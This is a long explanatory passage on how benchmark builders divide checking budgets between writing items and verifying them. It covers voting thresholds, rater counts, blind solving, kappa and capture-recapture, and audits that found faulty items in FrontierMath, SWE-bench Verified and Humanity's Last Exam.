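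The cost of a new item also differs between benchmarks. Someone building a toxicity detection test can collect another comment from the internet for almost nothing, so nearly all of the budget goes to labels. But a mathematician has to spend time writing each new FrontierMath problem before anyone checks it.

Expert benchmarks also tend to have more than two possible answers per item, which the theorem doesn't cover. Dorner and Hardt think voting might provide more information in that case. Two mathematicians who each make a mistake in a long calculation will rarely get the same wrong number, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right than agreement on a yes-or-no question. Repeated checks of such items are probably somewhat more useful than under the two-answer formulas.

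### How expensive an item must be before repeated checks pay

Dorner and Hardt don't calculate when an item becomes costly enough to justify repeated checks, but their comparison extends easily to this case. Suppose that writing an item costs as much as $c$ checks. An item with one check then costs $c+1$, and an item with three costs $c+3$, so the same budget buys $(c+3)/(c+1)$ times as many items if each gets only one check. The clarity of a gap grows with the square root of the number of items. Three checks therefore rank models better than one when

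$$\bigl(1+2q(1-q)\bigr)^2 > \frac{c+3}{c+1}.$$

If items are free, $c$ is 0 and the right side is 3, while the left side can't exceed 2.25, so single checks always win. As $c$ grows, the right side falls towards 1, and three checks eventually win unless the checkers are perfect. The break-even cost depends heavily on how accurate they are:

| Accuracy of one check | Accuracy of a majority of three | Gain in signal | Break-even cost of writing an item, in checks |
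|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | × 1.42 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 89.6% | × 1.32 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | × 1.18 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 99.3% | × 1.10 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 99.97% | × 1.02 | 49 |

For checkers who are right at least 90% of the time, the break-even cost is about 1 divided by twice their error rate, minus 1. More accurate checkers raise the break-even cost because they leave fewer errors for a second and third check to remove.

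The cost of writing has to include rejected items, which were the great majority for Humanity's Last Exam. If the author's answer serves as one of the three judgements, $c$ covers only the rest of the author's work.

The best number of checks per item also depends on the type of check. Suppose an accepted item represents ten hours of an expert's time. If a check is a half-hour reading, $c$ is 20, and three readings are worth the time even if each is 95% accurate. If a check is a fresh solution that takes five hours, $c$ is only 2, and three solutions are worth the time only if each is right less than about 82% of the time. A competent solver who works through the whole problem may well do better than that. For ranking, a builder might therefore reasonably collect several quick readings of each item but only one full solution.

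All these figures depend on checkers making their mistakes independently. Real checkers often don't, because a hard item can mislead several experts in the same way, and a checker who reads the author's solution first may accept its error. In the extreme case that Dorner and Hardt mention, all annotators are right about some items and all are wrong about the others, so a vote is no more accurate than a single annotator's label.

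Suppose a single check is right 90% of the time, but half of the errors fall on items that every checker gets wrong. A majority of three is then right 94.2% of the time instead of 97.2%, and voting multiplies the signal by 1.11 instead of 1.18. The break-even cost nearly doubles, from 4.1 checks to 8. Shared errors are a bigger problem for estimating a model's accuracy, because 5% of the reference answers will be wrong however many checkers vote. A builder would then gain more by hiding the author's answer from the checkers, or by finding a checker with different training, than by adding a fourth and fifth similar vote.

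### When people legitimately disagree

So far we have assumed that when annotators disagree, someone has made a mistake. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem but less so for judging whether a comment is offensive. If 60 out of 100 people call a comment offensive, a benchmark builder may want to know whether a model reflects that split, which a single label can't show.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a budget for both kinds of task. Their simulator imitates the answers in existing collections of human ratings. One of these has 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people, and another has 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people. The simulator also generates answers for two models, one better than the other by a set amount. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of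 raters per item from 1 to 500 to find the smallest budget at which the difference between the models became statistically significant.

They compared the models by several measures. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the raters' most common one. *Total variation* compares the whole distribution of answers. If 60% of raters and 90% of a model's answers call a comment offensive, the total variation is 0.3, and a lower value is better. The smallest sufficient budgets on these two measures were:

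| Source of the simulated ratings | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 answer options | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 answer options | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

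For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five cases, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. The exception had 12 answer options, so repeated ratings probably helped identify the most common answer. Another simulation, based on the toxicity data, had a budget of 2,500 ratings. The better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater per comment, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. Some of the failures with a hundred raters were probably ties, since the budget then covered only 25 comments.

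The argument for many raters depends on measures such as total variation. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the study for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

This advice needs some caution. With 120 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, which would leave out most of the ways a comment can be toxic. With 240 raters per tweet, a budget of 250 covers a single tweet. The choice of statistic also matters. At the budgets in the table, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item, even though the smallest p-values came with 40 or more. Pandita and colleagues note that they couldn't afford to collect new ratings to confirm the results,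 and that they tried only one model of how errors arise.

An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that the best division depends on the measure, but its budgets were much larger than Korn and Welty's 1,000 ratings. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's ratings and people's) required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. The number needed also rises as the models become more similar, so a builder can't simply adopt either figure.

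*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) gives some reason to spread labels across more items even when annotators disagree. It examines how well a few labels predict the judgements of a whole panel of annotators in three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. A second additional label on the same item improved the prediction by only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over all the items beat concentrating it on some of them at all 15 budgets the researchers tried, and the difference was significant at 14. The aim was to predict as many panels as possible, so a builder who wants to know how divided people are over a particular item still needs many raters for it.

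For most exam-style benchmarks, the way to resolve a disagreement between raters is to bring in more expertise or improve the question. Many raters are useful when the test should measure the disagreement itself, as with offensiveness, the safety of advice or the quality of an essay. A benchmark with both kinds of item could sensibly use more raters for the second kind.

### Calling a third checker only when needed

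The number of checks can vary from item to item. Two experts can judge each item, with a third judging it only if they disagree. On a question with two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Two experts who are each 90% accurate disagree on 18% of items, so this method takes an average of 2.18 checks per item instead of 3.

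Dorner and Hardt mention that adding a third check only after a disagreement might make repeated labels more competitive, but they don't analyze it. The break-even calculation gives an idea of how much it helps. For checkers who are 80% accurate, repeated checks become worthwhile once writing an item costs as much as 0.8 checks, down from 1.7. At 90% accuracy this threshold falls from 4.1 checks to 2.0, and at 95% from 9 to 4.5. A builder who has to commission every item could easily exceed these lower thresholds. If items are free, single checks are still better for ranking.

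The weakness is that an item gets no third check when the first two experts agree on a wrong answer. If both are 90% accurate and err independently, this happens on 1% of items. In the earlier example, where half of the errors fall on items that every checker gets wrong, it happens on 5.3%. The scheme saves money by treating agreement as evidence that an answer is correct, and this evidence is weaker when checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

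The number of checks can also depend on how reliable each annotator has been. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that collects labels for an item until the estimated probability of the leading answer passes a threshold. In simulations with ten annotators and 15,000 labels, the method labelled about 50% more items in one setting and 23% more in another for the same budget. It was meant for producing training data, but a test builder could use the same stopping rule.

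If the only aim is to choose between particular models by accuracy, only the items they answer differently need labels, because the models score the same on the rest. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, found that labels for these items were enough to settle every choice by accuracy in 108 comparisons on nine datasets.

Kuboyama also gives an exact rule for stopping early, which is to stop once the remaining labels could not change the winner. Suppose two models disagree on 70 of 500 two-answer items, and model A is right on 45 of these and model B on 25. Model A is certain to win once the checkers have found it right on 36 of the 70. If they check the 70 items in random order, they reach that point after about 56 checks on average and can leave the other 444 items unchecked.

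The saving is smaller for open-ended questions. Two models that both appear to fail may have given different answers, and one of those answers may be right if the reference answer is wrong, so someone has to check these items too. The saving also shrinks if the score takes the models' confidence into account, for example by letting each model start with the questions it is most sure of. Two models can then give identical answers and still score differently if one is more confident in its mistakes. For such a score, Kuboyama found that determining the winner took 56–57% of the labels on average, even when someone who already knew all the labels chose the most useful ones.

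When experts must grade every model's output by hand, as the translators did for Riley and colleagues, the budget also has to cover each additional model. Zouhar and colleagues start by grading all the models on a few items and then concentrate on the leaders. In one version, the model currently in first place is twice as likely to be graded next as the second and three times as likely as the third. All the models go through the items in the same order, so any two can still be compared on the items they share. Concentrating on the leaders separates them better for the same number of grades, but it leaves the weaker models' scores less precise.

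Checks aimed at the items on which a few models disagree lose some of their value when a new model arrives. The new model will disagree with the others on different items, including some that no one has checked, and its developers will probably want to know its accuracy as well as its rank. Builders who expect a benchmark to be used for several years have good reason to give every item at least one independent check and to save the adaptive schemes for second and third checks.

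## Writing items and checking them twice

A careful benchmark builder first writes rules for what counts as a correct answer and tries them on a small sample. The builder then recruits experts by speciality and collects a question, an answer and the reasoning from each author. A second expert solves the item without seeing the answer, and someone else settles any disagreement. The builder then keeps, repairs or discards the item.

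Real projects follow this only in part. The accounts by OpenAI, Phan and colleagues and Epoch AI show how differently three well-known benchmarks went about it:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the items | Users and developers of 12 Python projects, in the course of their work | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics | More than 60 mathematicians |
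| What authors gained | Nothing, since the material already existed | Co-authorship, and prizes for the best 550 questions | A fee that rose with difficulty |
| Who checked | Three hired developers per item | One to three reviewers with graduate degrees, then organisers and expert reviewers | Expert mathematicians, with a second review of a random sample |
| What they checked | Clarity of the report, fairness of the tests | Wording and difficulty, and the solution if that took five minutes or less | Correctness, ambiguity and difficulty |
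| Outcome | 500 kept out of 1,699 | 2,500 published out of about 13,000 reviewed | 350 problems, later cut to 338 |

In none of the three do the makers report that a second expert solved every item blind.

### Rules and a pilot

HLE's rules required questions to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and impossible to look up. They excluded open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. FrontierMath's narrower rules required each answer to be an integer or another mathematical object, such as a matrix, that a program can compare with the reference. A model also had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Rules like these prevent whole classes of faulty items, such as questions for which both 3.1 and 3.14 might be acceptable answers.

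Even when the grading rules are good, the grader can misapply them. HLE uses an AI model, o3-mini, to compare each answer with the reference. This allows a fraction to match the equivalent decimal, but the model can also misjudge a match. FrontierMath's grading programs are stricter, but they can have bugs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the grader for one problem. After regrading old submissions, it listed GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 as having solved the problem. A builder can find many such faults in advance by running each grader on the reference answer, the same answer in other forms, and a few plausible wrong answers.

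OpenAI wrote rules for judging SWE-bench's items rather than for writing them, because the items already existed. Developers rated each report for vagueness and each set of hidden tests for unfairness on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant the item was unfit for use. They could also describe any other serious problem in their own words, which is sensible because the designers of a form may not think of every fault.

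A pilot shows whether annotators understand the rules in the same way. Several annotators judge the same few dozen items, and if most of their disagreements concern one rule, the wording of that rule is probably unclear. OpenAI's engineers did something similar when they began by labelling 50 items with great care. They then used these items as the entry test for the developers they hired and gave each candidate detailed feedback. A shared test and feedback teach everyone the same standard, including any mistakes in it. A small pilot can also miss rare problems. If a type of fault affects 2% of items, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in a sample of 50.

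### Recruiting by speciality

General ability is a poor substitute for knowledge of the exact field. Epoch AI showed some of FrontierMath's research-level problems to Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He said they were not really in his area and looked like "things I had no idea how to solve". He could tell they were hard, but someone else would have had to check the answers.

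HLE let reviewers choose submissions in their own domain. Mathematicians finished FrontierMath's hardest tier at a 2025 meeting, for which Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that depended on a technique from their own research, and to discuss its design with the colleagues closest to them in subject. OpenAI's developers were experienced in Python but did not necessarily know the projects they were judging, though they had time to study the code. That is probably enough to see that a bug report is vague, but it is less adequate for recognising that a test enforces a convention that everyone on the project knows and the report never mentions.

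In very small fields, a checker with the same speciality as an item's author is more likely to make the same mistakes, because the few people who can check the item have often learned from the same textbooks as the author, or from the author. A checker from a neighbouring field is more likely to solve the problem by another method.

### What the pay rewards

HLE offered prizes and co-authorship only for questions that leading AI models failed. This filter lets through hard questions, but also questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. It can therefore substantially raise the share of wrong reference answers among the questions that pass.

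Suppose that 5% of drafts have a wrong reference answer, and that models solve 80% of the sound drafts and never match a wrong reference answer. Out of 1,000 drafts, 190 sound ones and all 50 wrong ones pass the filter, so 21% of the drafts that pass are wrong. If better models solve 95% of the sound drafts, that share rises to 51%. This could matter in practice. If one in twenty of HLE's 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and all of these passed, they made up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reviewers received. The true figure is unknown, partly because authors could try several versions of a question.

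Letting authors revise questions that the models have solved creates an incentive problem. An author can make the question harder, but can also keep rewording it until the models fail, perhaps because it has become ambiguous. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, HLE's guidelines encouraged authors to change details such as the number of answer choices when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a reasonable way to prevent lucky guesses, but each revised question needs a new check.

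FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, blames HLE's incentive for the errors it found in the benchmark. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, it reports that published research directly contradicts 29% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. HLE's makers found a lower rate, and neither figure shows how much of the error came from the prizes and how much from hurried review.

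FrontierMath's question writers earned money for every question that met the criteria. An Epoch AI advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, evidently for FrontierMath, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty. Epoch AI expected them to earn about $10,000 a month on average. That means $8,000 in bonuses, from eight of the hardest questions or about 27 of the easiest. Writers also had to review each other's questions, but the bonus counted only the questions they delivered, so reviewing earned nothing extra and took time from writing.

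Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that, for the hardest tier, mathematicians received $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Thirty of them met for a weekend in Berkeley, worked in groups of six, and found ten such problems. Ken Ono, one of the leaders, posed what he considered a good doctoral-level question, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. Here, too, a problem with a wrong reference answer would have earned as much as a hard one unless a reviewer noticed the error.

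FrontierMath's hardest tier doesn't seem to have the most errors, though one might expect it to. When Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026, it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 others (43%). With only 50 problems in the tier, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance, but the similar rates suggest that rewarding model failures was not the main source of FrontierMath's errors.

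Nova-Math, a benchmark project supported by the South Korean government, removes much of the temptation to hunt for questions that models fail. Its *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark* promises payment for every accepted item in four tiers, one of which is "Easy", and tells authors not to enter their questions into AI chat services, which also keeps the questions private. The drawback is that some items will be too easy to distinguish between strong models, and the organisers have to find out which ones later.

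A builder can also pay for accuracy, either by withholding part of the writer's fee until an independent solver reaches the same answer or by paying people who find confirmed errors. Epoch AI was already offering bounties for errors when it announced FrontierMath. Bounties attract people who enjoy finding mistakes, but they work badly for secret items because only people with access can check them.

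### Question, answer and reasoning

An HLE submission included the question, the answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. The rationale takes some effort to write but makes later steps much easier. A checker who gets a different answer can compare the two arguments and find the line where they diverge. Authors also catch some of their own mistakes, because writing the rationale forces them to go through their work again. In SWE-bench, the developers' original repair serves the same purpose, since it shows what the hidden tests were meant to verify.

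Questions are also most likely to leak during collection. Epoch AI's advertisement barred writers from keeping questions on Slack, Discord or Google Drive, and writers for the hardest tier had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and discuss their problems only through the messaging app Signal. These precautions make it less convenient to ask a colleague for a second opinion, so a project loses some of the informal checking that is a normal part of mathematical work.

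### Solving blind or reading the solution

A checker who solves an item before seeing the author's solution can't be led into repeating the solution's mistakes. They can also notice an unclear question more easily, because reading the solution first reveals what the author meant and makes a slip in the wording easy to overlook.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in the statement of one of FrontierMath's public problems and noted that several models had been correctly answering the question as misstated, presumably without receiving credit. The models had in effect done a blind check, and their agreement on an unexpected number was a sign that the text did not match the author's intention. An expert reading through the solution could have found every step correct and missed the error.

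The disadvantage of blind solving is that it creates many disputes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 items have wrong reference answers. A reader who notices half of them leaves five in the test. A blind solver who gets 80% of items right, and never makes the same mistake as the author, will disagree with all 10 wrong answers and with 18 of the 90 correct ones. This exposes all the errors, but someone has to settle 28 disputes, and the checker is wrong in most of them.

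When two people give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct on multiple-choice questions, which make up about a quarter of HLE, than on questions with long numerical answers. If a question has five options, two people who are both wrong will pick the same wrong option a quarter of the time, assuming they spread their choices evenly over the four wrong options. FrontierMath's rule against guessable answers makes lucky guesses by models less likely, and it also makes human checks more informative.

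Many items are too hard to solve blind. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that when eight human teams competed on a sample of FrontierMath problems, only about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. For the rest, no team's answer would have confirmed the reference. Failing to solve a problem is not evidence that the problem is faulty, so a builder should record "no answer" separately from "a different answer".

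Time is the other obstacle. Checking the solutions to HLE's 13,000 submissions for five minutes each would have taken reviewers about 1,080 hours, and solving every question blind, at two hours each, would have taken 26,000. The organisers could have saved most of that time by reading all 13,000 questions quickly and having experts spend 5,000 hours solving only the 2,500 chosen for publication.

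The two methods also combine well. Checkers can work on the item for a fixed time, submit their answer or say that they have none, and only then open the author's solution. This records their answer before the author's solution can influence it. Items that nobody solved still get a careful reading, and the builder should mark them in the published data as checked only by reading. Users can then calculate separate scores for the items that someone solved independently.

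### Settling disagreements

An adjudicator ideally sees both solutions without names and looks for the first step at which they differ. This catches mistaken objections as well as real errors. When Phan and colleagues reviewed HLE's biology, chemistry and health questions, counting any single reviewer's objection would have put the disagreement rate at 25%. After several experts had considered each case, the rate was 18%. More than a quarter of the objections were therefore rejected, in some cases because one expert knew of an old paper that the others had missed.

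Item authors should have a chance to reply to objections, as they did in HLE's audits, because the first objection often comes from someone who knows less about the topic than they do. But an author whose prize or co-authorship depends on the item has good reason to defend it, and an adjudicator from outside the field may defer to the person with more publications. If both sides are reasonable, the question is ambiguous and the item is faulty, whoever wins the argument.

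OpenAI avoided adjudication by discarding any item that at least one of its three developers rated severely. Suppose each developer notices 70% of faulty items and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would remove 97% of the faulty items and 27% of the sound ones. Requiring two votes out of three would remove only 3% of the sound items but let 22% of the faulty ones through. The strict rule makes sense when candidates are free, as they were for SWE-bench. Applied to FrontierMath with the same error rates, it would discard more than a quarter of the sound problems, each of which cost up to $1,000 and often much more.

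### Keep, repair or discard

Whether developers repair or discard a faulty item depends largely on how much it costs to replace. OpenAI repaired none of the items its developers rejected, while Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems in June 2026 and removed only 12. Changing one word of a question can change its answer, so a repaired item needs another independent check by someone other than the person who repaired it.

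OpenAI's figures also show that items with vague reports are hard to repair, because most of them have unfair tests too. Developers flagged 38.3% of the candidates for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, which could reject a valid fix. These add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% failed for any reason, so at least 31% of the candidates, or about four out of five of those with vague reports, must have had both faults. This would be expected if the tests demand details that the report leaves out, and a builder would have to rewrite the report and the tests together to make such an item fair.

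Discarding items can change what a test measures. The developers estimated that 22% of the 1,699 candidates, or about 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI included as many of these as it could, but the final 500 contain just 45. If no other long tasks passed the screening, the pass rate was only 12% for long tasks, compared with about 37% for shorter ones. Long tasks may have more faults, or reviewers may just find more to object to in them.

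GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the verified set, but part of that increase could reflect easier items. OpenAI checked this by comparing scores within each band of difficulty. Scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most items, so removing unfair items must account for some of the increase. A builder who discards many items should always make this comparison and also check whether the discarded items come mainly from one subject.

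### Measuring agreement with kappa

Benchmark makers often report how frequently two checkers agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading when most items are sound, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. Suppose two experts judge 200 items:

| | Expert B: valid | Expert B: faulty | Total |
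|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: valid | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Expert A: faulty | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 180 items, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 90%. Each expert calls 85% of the items valid. Two people who did that at random would both say "valid" on 0.85² = 72.25% of items and both say "faulty" on 0.15² = 2.25%. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 74.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the experts achieved:

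$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

This is so much lower than 90% because the two experts agreed on only half of the 40 items in the table that at least one of them called faulty. For a builder deciding what to discard, those 40 items matter more than the 160 that both experts approved.

Kappa depends strongly on how common faults are. If the experts had agreed that 178 items were valid and two were faulty, and had again split evenly over 20, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.11. The lower kappa reflects how rarely these experts agree about which items are faulty. Because kappa varies with the fault rate, it is hard to compare across benchmarks with different fault rates, and a builder should publish the four counts along with the coefficient.

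A low kappa in a pilot usually means that the rules are unclear or that some annotators lack the expertise. Even a high kappa shows only that the checkers agree, and two readers can agree by accepting the same flawed solution. A given kappa is therefore better evidence that the answers are correct when checkers solve the items blind than when they read the solutions.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

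Two independent checks also let researchers estimate how many faults both checkers missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a test set and another finds 15, and that 10 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, a success rate of two-thirds. If that rate holds for all the faults in the set, the first reviewer's 20 are two-thirds of the total, so there are about 30. In general, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ faults on the two lists and $m$ on both,

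$$N \approx \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five are probably still undetected. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The usual 95% interval for the total extends to about 36, so as many as 11 faults could remain even if all the assumptions hold.

The lists should contain only faults that an adjudicator has confirmed, because false alarms rarely appear on both lists and so inflate the estimated number of missed faults. In the kappa example, each expert flagged 30 items, 20 of which were flagged by both, giving an estimate of 45 faults, including five that neither found. If the adjudicator confirms the 20 shared flags but only five of each expert's other ten, the estimate falls to about 31, and the experts have already found 30 of those.

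Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and are harder to detect. The formula assumes that a fault one reviewer has found is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some faults are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. The obvious ones appear on both lists, which makes $m$ large and the estimate small.

Suppose a set has 40 faults, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of noticing each obvious fault and a 10% chance of noticing each subtle one. On average each finds 18, with 13 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 25. The reviewers have found 23 different faults and would conclude that about two are left, when there are 17. Faults that neither reviewer could notice, such as an error in a theorem that both learned as students, don't affect the calculation.

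When the reviewers have similar training, the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. It improves if they work differently, for example if one solves the items blind and the other checks the author's reasoning line by line. If each then finds faults the other tends to miss, the overlap shrinks and the estimate may be too high, which is a safer error when deciding whether to pay for another round of checks.

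A second review by similar experts can miss many errors, as it did with FrontierMath. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The set had grown in the meantime, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same problems, but the additions alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

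## What audits found in benchmarks that experts had already checked

Experts reviewed every item in FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam before release. Auditors later found faults in 42% of the items in FrontierMath and at least 15% of the items in each of the other two. The percentages are hard to compare because the auditors examined different kinds of items and defined faults differently. The highest percentages come from items that models had failed.

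### FrontierMath: from one problem in twenty to two in five

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it considered the 5% error rate from its second reviews comparable to that of other major datasets, such as ImageNet. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, and counts fatal ambiguities in the problem statement as well as mistakes in the answer key or the grading program. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% to be safe.

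Epoch AI used that rate to estimate how many problems were still too hard for AI. Across all the runs it had collected from many models, 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, were solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that rerunning the same models indefinitely would raise this to no more than 70%. If another 10% of the problems were faulty, the remaining 20% were presumably beyond the models of the time.

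The 2026 revision undermines this reasoning. Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the same share that no model had solved by October 2025. These may not be the same problems, since a model can sometimes guess what an ambiguous question means. But if the overlap was large, models had already solved most of the sound problems, and much of the apparent limit on their ability came from errors in the benchmark.

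An AI-assisted review uncovered the errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on the page for its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the 350 problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. The list later grew from roughly 117 problems to 147. The additional errors may have come from the human reviewers or from the rest of the AI review, which was still under way in May.

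Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these "small but critical errors". Most were small enough to repair, but a slip in the last line of a calculation makes a reference answer as wrong as a mistaken proof does.

All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 had rejected all correct answers, a model that good would have scored only about 50% on the old version. Readers would have concluded that half the problems were still too hard for it, although its rank would have been about right.

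The repairs seem to have worked, at least in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra later matched the reference answer on 40 of the 41 private problems, so at most one can still be impossible to pass. A matched reference answer could still be wrong, but only if the model made the same mistake.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject good repairs

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark it had screened in 2024. The audit covered 138 of the 500 items, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers, twice as many as in the original screening, judged each item independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. A flaw counted as a fault only if it made the item extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or a human.

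The engineers found such flaws in 82 of the 138 items, or 59.4%. That is 16.4% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 items are all sound. The tests were too narrow in 49 items and too wide in 26, and seven items had other problems.

A test is too narrow if it accepts only one way of doing the job. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the user's report. A model that gets the diagrams right without creating a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

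A test is too wide if it checks for anything the report didn't ask for. In SymPy, the function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by another number. A user reported that it missed the solution 0 in some cases. SymPy's developers fixed this together with two other reported issues, and their tests cover all three, but the benchmark item contains only the first report. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem the user had reported but failed the tests for the other two issues.

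Project developers wrote these tests to confirm their own repair, so the tests naturally follow that repair's names and scope. The strict 2024 screening let through surprisingly many of them. If each of the three developers screening an item had independently noticed 70% of the faults, as in an earlier example, only about 46 faulty items would have got through even if all 1,699 candidates had been faulty, but at least 82 did. The screeners must have noticed far fewer than 70% of the faults, rated faults as minor, or tended to overlook the same ones.

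Several people could easily overlook the same fault. To catch the one in the Pylint item, a reader has to notice that one name in an import line appears nowhere in the report. For the SymPy item, the reader has to realise that some of the tests belong to bug reports that aren't part of the item. Failed attempts by a capable model make such faults easier to spot, because a repair that does what the user asked and still fails draws attention to the test.

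OpenAI retired the benchmark instead of correcting the items and recalculating the scores, so the effect on scores has to be estimated. If all 82 faulty items were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures, of which only about 13 would be the model's own mistakes.

Models passed some of the faulty items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently helped by memorized training data. If memorization explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the score, and an equally skilled model without it would trail by more than the smallest gap that 500 items can reliably detect. Faults can therefore change the ranking of the leading models as well as their scores.

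### Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answers and unsettled ones

FutureHouse estimated that 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the company used independent subject experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature to check 321 questions. The literature supported about 50% of the reference answers. For the remaining 20% or so, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. Counting ambiguous questions as faulty would add many of these, which could bring the total close to half.

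The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller, vetted version of the test.

HLE's organisers had conducted two audits of their own before release. For each one, students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. The organisers, the question's author and the auditors then discussed each reported error until they agreed. Many errors in the first audit involved open-ended questions, rounded numbers, or contributors whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. The organisers removed or revised similar questions before auditing a new sample. They finally estimated an error rate of 15.4% for the public set, with a sampling error of about ±5 points. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions by several experts found an error rate of 18%.

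*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives several reasons why outside reviewers might find more errors than there are. One fair objection is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while some reviewers looked for evidence that would support an open-ended answer. The paper also notes that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which other people can't easily check in the literature. This is less reassuring, because such an answer rests on one person's word, which double-checking is supposed to prevent. It also doesn't explain why published research contradicts an answer rather than just failing to support it.

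Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba re-examined all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and several AI models attempted each item eight times. Alibaba's own experts then made the decision, approving 668 items without changes. If an item looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another expert chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 that the researchers classed as uncertain.

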